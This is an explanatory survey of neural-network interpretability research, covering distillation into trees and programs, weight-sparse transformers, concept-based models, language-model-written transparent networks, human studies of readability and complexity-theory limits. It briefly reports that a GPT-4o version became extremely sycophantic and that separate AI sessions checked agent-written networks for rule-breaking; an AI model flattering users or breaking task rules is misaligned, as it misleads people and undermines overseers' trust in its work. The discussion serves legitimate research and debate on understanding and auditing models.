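### Copying a trained network into a tree or a program

The owner of a network that works well may want a readable copy. Making one is usually harder than fitting a readable model to the original data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* explains that a simple model can ignore noise in real outcomes without becoming less accurate, but a network's outputs contain no noise. The copy has to reproduce every quirk of the network or match it less closely.

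In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues presented VIPER, a method for copying a neural network's policy into a decision tree. A tree trained only on the network's own games has no examples of the unfamiliar situations its mistakes lead to. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the action the network would have taken in each situation the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training data, and fits a new tree.

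VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the choice of action matters more. In Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is far away. If the best action there is worth 10 points and the worst 9.9, the situation gets a weight of 0.1, the difference between the two. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst action is worth 0, the weight is 10. The tree therefore uses its limited number of branches mainly to get the high-weight situations right.

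VIPER's trees performed as well as the original networks on two versions of Pong and on CartPole. For the simpler version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree never loses, a kind of guarantee that is much harder to get for a network. The trees worked from quantities such as the ball's position rather than raw pixels.

A decision tree that copies a network's behaviour doesn't show how the network produces it. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to recover the algorithms learned by recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Their method, MIPS, simplifies a trained network, looks for whole numbers or bits that could represent its hidden states, and searches for formulas that update them. It then writes the result as Python code.

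A network that adds two binary numbers from right to left is a good illustration. Its hidden state has to carry only one fact, whether there is a 1 to carry, so the states fall into two clusters. Once these are labelled c = 0 and c = 1, the eight possible combinations of a, b and c give the rules

output digit = remainder of (a + b + c) after division by 2

new c = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 2, otherwise 0

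MIPS recovered working programs for 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is now of little use. MIPS remains interesting because it gets the program from the weights, without needing a known solution. But it depends on hidden states that reduce to a few whole numbers or bits, which a model of proteins is unlikely to have.

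In 2026, Xinting Huang and colleagues extended the idea to transformers by translating trained ones into RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention and layers of neurons.

### Training a network to be legible

No short program or tree can do everything a language model does, so some researchers keep the network but train it under restrictions that make it easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

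The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the network at its average activation. When sparse models and ordinary, dense models predicted code equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

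One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron flags where the quotation opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head finds the flagged position and copies the type of quotation mark to the current position. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.04 over 50. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also cause the opposite error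 by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. These successful predictions are better evidence that the researchers understand the circuit than its small size is.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still list both problems as unsolved. Gao and colleagues also needed about a day of work for each of the three circuits they examined closely, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

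The extra training time may matter less for a small specialised model. If a policy normally trains in a minute, training that takes a thousand times as long would finish in about 17 hours. But the published tests cover language models, so it isn't known whether a sparse policy or protein model would be as readable.

For existing dense networks, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type, translated that change through a bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on the colon that ends certain lines of Python.

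### How much of a sparse network is readable?

A small circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do on other inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters.

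They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and separately only where it doesn't. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 8 of those units, and restoring it everywhere else removes 1, the rule scores 0.8, the smaller of 8/10 and 1 − 1/10. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75, covered at most half the text, and held up on text the language model hadn't seen.

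In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights passed the strictest version of this test. In another sparse model 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in a matching dense model and 0.4% in a dense model from the Pythia family. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no reliable short description. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

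Researchers can also restrict a model's activations instead of its weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

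Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability of "eat" as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". When the researchers set a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. Removing the 11 neurons still left a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons could partly replace them. Fourteen of 15 further examples also had small circuits, and the median size was 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a layer limited to 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

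A third approach builds a vocabulary of concepts into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. The developers labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model expresses its internal vector as a sum of concepts and a remainder, so anyone can calculate how much each concept adds to a word's score and increase or decrease that amount. The developers report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

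Steerling's penalty is so much smaller than OpenAI's because it makes far less of the network readable. The concept layer holds about 4% of the weights. The rest form a large transformer that determines which concepts apply, and nobody has explained how.

### Writing the weights to be understood

A language model can also write a readable network from scratch. In the MIT study of weight-space programming, the networks only had to work. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, also required that people be able to understand every change. They had Claude write small transformers for 17 tasks without training them, score them on examples, and revise them 30 to 50 times. Separate AI sessions checked the results for rule-breaking.

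With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The networks mostly implement textbook methods. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with

(|A − B|, min(A, B))

Starting from 84 and 36, this gives (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12) and (0, 12), so the answer is 12. The same two-neuron network computes the absolute value as ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A), and the smaller number is A − ReLU(A − B). The whole calculation uses a block of three ReLU units repeated 1,000 times. Once the networks were accurate, Claude made them smaller, and the smallest perfect networks had a median size of 166 weights.

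Mehta and colleagues then tested readability by having one Claude session describe each finished network in at most 200 words and another rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100%, but a control session with no description also scored 100% on all of these tasks, so the scores alone mean little. Networks rebuilt from descriptions had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, while the controls had about 2,000 times as many, so the descriptions conveyed the particular design as well as the task. Because language models both wrote and read the descriptions, the test doesn't show that a person could follow them, and some are dense with technical detail.

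Language was much harder, because nobody knows a complete procedure for it. The network that judges whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after words such as "not". Another sorts questions into six types with 87.3% accuracy by looking for keywords. At recognising paraphrases, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer. Networks rebuilt from descriptions lost 1.4 percentage points on average across the language tasks. Their mistakes had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals' mistakes, compared with 0.51 for the controls.

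The method has also produced models of the brain. Claude or Gemini writes code that computes features of a picture or sound, and an ordinary regression fits these features to recorded brain activity, so this use of the method does involve training. An 865-line program, built from 14 kinds of computation such as edge detection and the curvature of outlines, predicted activity in the visual cortex better than earlier readable models. It matched AlexNet, a trained image classifier, in early visual areas but fell behind in later ones, where its correlation was 0.317 and AlexNet's was 0.391.

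A description of this program preserved less than the algorithmic descriptions did. Versions rebuilt from it reached an average correlation of 0.451, against 0.488 for the original. Standard edge filters already reach 0.430, so the rebuilt versions recovered only 37% of the original's improvement over those filters.

The most useful discovery came from a model that predicted well for the wrong reason. Claude was writing features to predict a person's brain activity as they listened to stories. In one step, the correlation rose from 0.067 to 0.104, above the 0.079 achieved with the language model GPT-2 XL. The new features encoded only how far into the story each word came. Recordings in this dataset start unusually high and end unusually low, regardless of the story's content. Like the asthma curve, the features were accurate on the data but useless for the researchers' purpose, which the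 researchers discovered because they could read the features.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the agents combined known ideas and didn't invent new principles, and that their networks use few stages in a row. These limits probably explain why the networks fall behind trained ones on harder tasks. They also make the networks unlikely to replace a model whose value lies in something nobody knew before.

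### Readable structure, unexplained variables

A decision tree that first tests whether "hidden feature 17" exceeds 0.3 is easy to follow, but it doesn't show what the model is responding to. Most of the readable models above avoid this problem by using named inputs, such as a defendant's age or the position of a ball. A simple formula based on Ms. Pac-Man's unnamed bytes, or on the protein feature that responds to runs of alanine, would not explain what those inputs represent.

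In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to networks whose layers mirror the steps of a known algorithm. The explanation of the design is the same whatever the network's weights are. After training, it may no longer be clear what the particular weights stand for, even though the diagram of the network looks as readable as before.

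Their remedy is to start with weights that carry out a known algorithm exactly and to limit how far training can move them:

distance between the new weights and the original weights ≤ R

One application of this approach recognises textures, starting from a standard method that measures patterns at several scales. Under certain conditions, a smaller R provably gives a tighter limit on how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. The trained network keeps its original interpretation only roughly, and the approach needs a suitable algorithm to start from.

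Where no such algorithm exists, a readable structure can still make edits safer. Suppose an additive risk model includes a blood marker nobody can explain. An engineer can see exactly which patients the marker affects and by how much, and she can cap its curve so that it never more than doubles anyone's odds of death. But she can't tell whether the curve is wrong. The doctors could question the asthma term only because they knew what asthma was and how hospitals treated it.

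## Are more complex models harder to explain?

The readable models in use so far are short rule lists, small trees and networks with few connections, which suggests that models get harder to explain as they grow more complex. But the answer depends on whether "complex" refers to the number of weights in a model, the number of inputs or rules a reader has to follow, the length of the shortest description that gets every output right, or the difficulty of the task, because these measures can often rank models differently.

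| Model | Stored numbers | Inputs | Shortest accurate description | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-neuron network for absolute values, plus a million pairs of neurons that cancel out | About 4 million | 1 | One line | Easy |
| A network that checks whether an odd number of 1,000 switches are on | A few thousand | 1,000 | One line | Easy |
| A list of random yes-or-no answers, one for every setting of 20 switches | About a million | 20 | About a million bits | No pattern to learn |
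| A program for 9 × 9 Go that always passes | Almost none | 81 | One line | Hard |

In the padded network, both neurons in each extra pair compute ReLU(x), and their output weights are 1 and −1, so they cancel out. This network has the most weights of the four models, but anyone could explain it in a sentence. The random list has only 20 inputs, but these have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and for nearly every such list, no rule much shorter than the list itself gives the right output for every setting. The Go program plays badly, so it can be simple even though its task is hard.

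### What people can follow

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of inputs to a model that predicted the prices of New York apartments. They asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices, most of them with the model's help. The model added up weighted inputs, either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and people either saw its formula or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions made the same predictions for nearly all of them.

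People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't use the model any better. On ordinary apartments, they strayed from its predictions about as much as people who had the eight-input model with its formula hidden. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

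The researchers suspected that the formula drew attention away from the apartment. People had also just tried to guess the model's prediction, and those who knew the formula may have stayed close to their high guess. In a third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and showing the formula no longer made a difference. In a fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but it made no significant difference when they saw one.

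The visible formula did help the researchers, who had designed the unusual apartments by looking at the weight on bathrooms and working out where the model would fail. A readable model can therefore help an analyst who has time to study it, even if it distracts someone who has to judge one case after another. The participants were members of the public using a single model, so doctors or engineers might behave differently.

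Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied the length and form of rules. They invented a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, which included passing a set of practice questions. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each new concept added about six. Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

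None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. People also took longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when each rule spelled it out. But each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, and a name might save time in a longer explanation.

These results matter for models that use quantities nobody has named. An explanation of one of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts has to teach the concept first, so it may be harder to follow than other explanations of the same length. People also found it harder to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change a recommendation than to predict the recommendation itself. Anyone planning an edit has to answer the first kind of question.

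The layout of an explanation can matter even if its inputs and outputs stay the same. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, compared three ways of deciding whether a vehicle approaching a checkpoint is hostile. The shortest is a tree that can stop after any question. It classifies a vehicle with several occupants as not hostile. It classifies a vehicle with only a driver as hostile if the vehicle doesn't slow down or there is another sign of a threat. A "complete" tree asks all three questions every time, so it has eight endings instead of four. A risk table lists the same eight cases.

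All three give the same answer in every case, but people learned the short tree faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure, and remembered it better in a surprise test. These differences were large, and the length of the shortest accurate description couldn't have predicted them because it is the same for all three.

### Opaque models that people predict just as well

A readable type of model isn't always easier to use. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared models that predict which Portuguese students will fail and which houses near Seattle are worth at least $645,000. They recruited 168 people working in education for the first task and 168 working in real estate for the second. Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a weighted sum, and one opaque model.

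Bell and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output for one student or house and to name the model's most important input. They found no significant difference between readable and opaque models on either task, and people rated the readable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the input at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true.

This doesn't show that people understood how the opaque models worked. They had seen a summary of which inputs mattered most, and both tasks were about what a model does, not how it does it. Some people also misunderstood the question about the most important input, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

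Bell and colleagues also measured how much less accurate the readable models were. They assumed officials could act on only a quarter of the cases, so they also calculated precision (the share of positive predictions that were correct) within the highest-ranked quarter.

| Data | Accuracy, best opaque model | Accuracy, best readable model | Precision in top quarter, opaque | Precision in top quarter, readable |
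|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 89% | 88% | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | 89% | 88% | 85% | 78% |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same, but the opaque model was clearly better at picking out the most valuable houses. An owner should therefore compare models on the decision they will support. INSEAD Knowledge describes a larger comparison, in which a more explainable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 benchmark datasets.

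Experts have taken part in only small studies of this kind. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases in a simulation with the help of an AI system. The format of the system's explanations affected how long the clinicians took, how much mental effort they reported and how much they trusted the system. The researchers detected no effect on diagnostic accuracy, though a study this small could easily miss one. Clinicians trusted highlighted text the most, but this doesn't show that it improved their diagnoses.

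### Does size make a network less readable?

Experiments on neural networks distinguish the number of weights from what an analyst has to read. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) expected units in larger networks to be easier to read, because a network with more units has less need to combine unrelated features in a single unit. They tested 767 units from nine image classifiers, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million.

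More than 1,900 people took part. For each unit, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every network, where guessing would give 50%. More weights didn't help, and neither did training on 400 million images instead of one million. People did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet.

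The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were those that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images, performance fell sharply. People can also pass this test when a unit responds to more than one kind of thing. If the examples for InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron included both cats and cars, people could recognise either without knowing what connects them.

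Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 also stayed readable at every size, and Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. These results agree with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that a network's size doesn't determine how readable its units are. However, Cammarata considers newer designs more readable, while Zimmermann and colleagues found them no more readable than older ones. Their methods differ too much to settle this disagreement, since Cammarata relied largely on expert judgement and Zimmermann and colleagues used a test with untrained participants.

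A larger model can take longer to explain even if every neuron is readable, because it may use many more neurons for each token, as the larger Gemma 3 models do.

Tracing a circuit in a large model has also been slow. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, finds the letter for the answer it has chosen to a multiple-choice question. Standard tools such as patching worked at this size and led them to a small set of attention heads and neuron blocks. Some of the heads seemed to track an answer's position in the list, such as "third item".

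That account became incomplete when the researchers replaced the usual letters A to D with random ones. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the work took months. The tools worked despite Chinchilla's size, but even a partial explanation of one narrow skill took a great deal of labour. Language models can now do much of this labour, so the time it took in 2023 is a poor guide to how long it would take today.

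### Which explanations are hard to compute?

Computer scientists can ask how the work of finding an explanation grows with the size of a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, did this for three questions about models with yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a hospital flags a patient when

3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 4

where each letter is 1 if the patient has a certain symptom and 0 otherwise. A patient with a and b scores 5, so the hospital flags her.

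- **What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?** Removing a leaves a score of 2, so one change is enough.
- **What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision?** The presence of a and b guarantees a score of at least 5 whatever the values of c and d. No single fact is enough.
- **How many patients with certain facts in common would the model flag?** Eight combinations of b, c and d are possible when a is present, and the hospital flags seven of them.

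This model is a perceptron, a network without hidden layers. Finding the smallest change that alters a perceptron's decision is easy because each input has a fixed effect on the score. An analyst reverses the input that moves the score furthest toward the other decision, then the next, until the decision changes. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so an analyst may have to try combinations, and there are more than a billion billion ways to choose ten inputs from 300.

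| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set of facts | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of cases flagged | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. "Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed answer appears to be hard. A #P-complete problem requires counting all the solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

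Networks with hidden layers are never easier to explain than trees or perceptrons. Which of those two is easier depends on the task, since it is easier to find the smallest sufficient set for a perceptron and to count cases for a tree. Barceló and colleagues don't regard computing time as the only measure of interpretability. A person could understand how the hospital's formula works without being able to count every combination it flags.

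In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits inside a network. One problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that by itself produces the network's output for a given input. This is NP-complete, and even coming reliably close to the smallest such circuit is hard. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

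Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits can look faithful in tests but fail elsewhere. The earlier network that matches the absolute value only for inputs of −10 or above is a simple example, since tests within that range can't reveal the error.

A less ambitious search can be quick. Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as it has either neuron A or both B and C, and that neuron D does nothing. An analyst removes neurons in alphabetical order. Removing A doesn't change the answer, because B and C remain. Removing B as well does change it, so the analyst puts B back and stops. The remaining circuit of B, C and D works and would break without B. But it contains the useless D, and A alone would have been enough.

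Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and prove that one can be found in polynomial time. They argue that a popular automatic method, which removes one part at a time when the resulting loss is small, succeeds mainly at this easier task. A quasi-minimal circuit is still useful to an engineer because it gives her at least one neuron whose removal is certain to break the circuit. But she can't assume that every part matters, or that the network has no other way to produce the behaviour.

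### What hardness proofs mean for trained networks

A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases people care about. Researchers usually prove that a query is hard by constructing networks that encode difficult logic puzzles, so that answering the query would also solve the puzzle. Ordinary training may rarely produce such networks. The networks that add modulo 113, for example, contain regular waves that an analyst can find with a Fourier transform, without searching through every set of neurons.

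Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have helpful structure of this kind, but find the experimental evidence discouraging so far. They also point out that NP-complete queries can be translated into logic problems that have good practical solvers. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies when explanations of combined models can be computed efficiently, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

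Some of this theory needs another look because OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) explains that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential.

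The NP-hardness results still hold because they don't depend on the refuted conjecture. They mean that a polynomial-time method for one of these queries would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. The results for #P and Σ₂ᵖ hold for similar reasons. A method can also be faster than exponential time and still be too slow to use. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential, but for n = 10,000 it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps.

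The results to recheck use a finer theory called parameterised complexity, which concerns whether the explosive part of the work can be confined to one quantity that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues show that many circuit queries are "W[1]-hard" even when the network is shallow or the circuit small, which researchers take to mean that no method can confine the work in this way. That interpretation depends on a conjecture that would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation doesn't disprove this conjecture, but it removes a main reason for believing it.

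The proofs of W[1]-hardness remain valid, because they only show that these queries are at least as hard as certain other problems, but it is now less certain how hard those other problems are. Barceló and colleagues' evidence that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones also uses parameterised complexity, so it needs rechecking too.

### How short can an accurate explanation be?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Rao proves that any explanation significantly shorter than this program gives the wrong output for at least one input. An explanation that was right for every input would itself be a program for the function, so it couldn't be significantly shorter than the shortest one.

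This limit depends on the function, not the number of weights, so the padded network can have a one-line explanation that is always right. The theorem also doesn't determine how often a short explanation will fail, since one wrong output in a billion would satisfy it.

Random functions have a stronger limit. Rao's proof shows that for a random list of yes-or-no answers, any description up to about 18% of the list's length will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this holds for any description even slightly shorter than the list, but that can't be right. A description could store 60% of the answers and guess the other 40%, getting about half of the guesses wrong, or 20% of all the answers. Trained networks, however, succeed because their data have patterns.

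Rao also considers functions that change gradually with their inputs. One way to describe such a function is to divide each input's range into intervals and list one output for every combination. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 values and eight inputs need 100 million. An additive model with eight inputs needs only ten values for each input's curve, or 80 in total. Having many inputs is therefore a much greater problem when they interact in complicated ways. Rao presents a matching lower limit for all such functions, but it can't hold for every one, since a constant function needs almost no description.

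A short description can still be hard for people to understand. A program that plays chess perfectly could be short, because it only has to search every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to run and wouldn't explain why a move is good. Similarly, AlphaZero learned from self-play, so its training code and random seeds could fully describe the final network if training were exactly repeatable. That description would be much shorter than the list of weights, but it wouldn't reveal any of the network's concepts.

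### Understanding that shortens a proof

Understanding a model can also shorten proofs about it. One could prove that the two-neuron network returns the absolute value of every whole number from −1,000,000 to 1,000,000 by running it about two million times. Someone who understands the network needs only two cases. If the input x is positive or zero, the first neuron returns x and the second returns 0. If x is negative, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x. This proof is shorter and also covers numbers outside the range.

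Jason Gross and colleagues applied this idea to trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied small transformers that find the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Checking them all proves the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

A transformer can find the largest number in a list by attending most strongly to that number and copying it. An analyst who shows that the weights implement this method can reason about a few numbers at a time instead of checking every list. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter guarantees.

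Leftover irregularities in the weights made it hard to keep a proof both short and tight. Suppose a network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and each of ten irregularities could reduce that margin by up to 1. In practice they may mostly cancel out, leaving the answer correct. A short proof that doesn't examine how they combine has to allow for a loss of 10, so it can't guarantee that the answer is correct. Examining them together would give a better guarantee but make the proof longer.

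This makes proof length a useful test of understanding. A vague explanation may satisfy a reader, but it won't shorten a proof unless it correctly describes something about the weights. So far, the method has worked only on very small networks, on tasks where the right answer is exactly defined. A hospital could use it to prove something about its model's outputs, but not that they are good medical advice.

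### Complex systems and the case against reduction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in an AI Frontiers article that looking for mechanisms inside large models is mostly misguided. He sees these models as complex systems whose behaviour comes from many weak connections acting together. He thinks researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule.

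His argument about length resembles Rao's. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, he argues, the model itself could probably be far smaller. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

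This is a strong argument against a short and complete explanation of a large language model. It is weaker against explanations of one behaviour, such as the 12-part circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark in a sparse transformer. It is also weaker for small models, such as the game policies that Astra read, which have 17,253 weights and take up about 69 kilobytes at four bytes per weight. But small models can still be hard to explain, as Filan's CoinRun networks showed.

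Hendrycks also warns that a compressed explanation leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The work on modular addition supports this. The general template that covers clock and pizza networks can't predict which pairs of numbers a network will get wrong, but the detailed formula for the pizza network can. In that case, the rare failures are a reason to study the mechanism more closely, rather than move to the higher-level description that Hendrycks recommends.

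The rest of his case is the field's record of methods that once looked promising and later disappointed, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. He concludes that the field deserves fewer resources. He wrote this in May 2025, before most of the work on neurons, sparse transformers and weight editing in 2026, so his verdict that the returns were roughly nonexistent needs updating.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to this kind of argument without naming Hendrycks. Potts points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which should make them easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. This is a good answer to the claim that networks are too complex to study, but a less convincing answer to the argument about length, because biologists don't have a one-paragraph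 explanation of a cell either. Potts admits that current methods may not be enough but is optimistic that researchers will find better ones.

Potts also disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing useful. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for analysing image classifiers to design a better one. The discovery of induction heads later led to improvements in another type of language model. These examples show that an analysis can be useful without explaining a whole model.

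Potts concedes more on safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or repair it. To assess a model's risk today, Potts would rely mainly on teams trying to make it misbehave, but he would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to start failing as models face more serious and adversarial situations.
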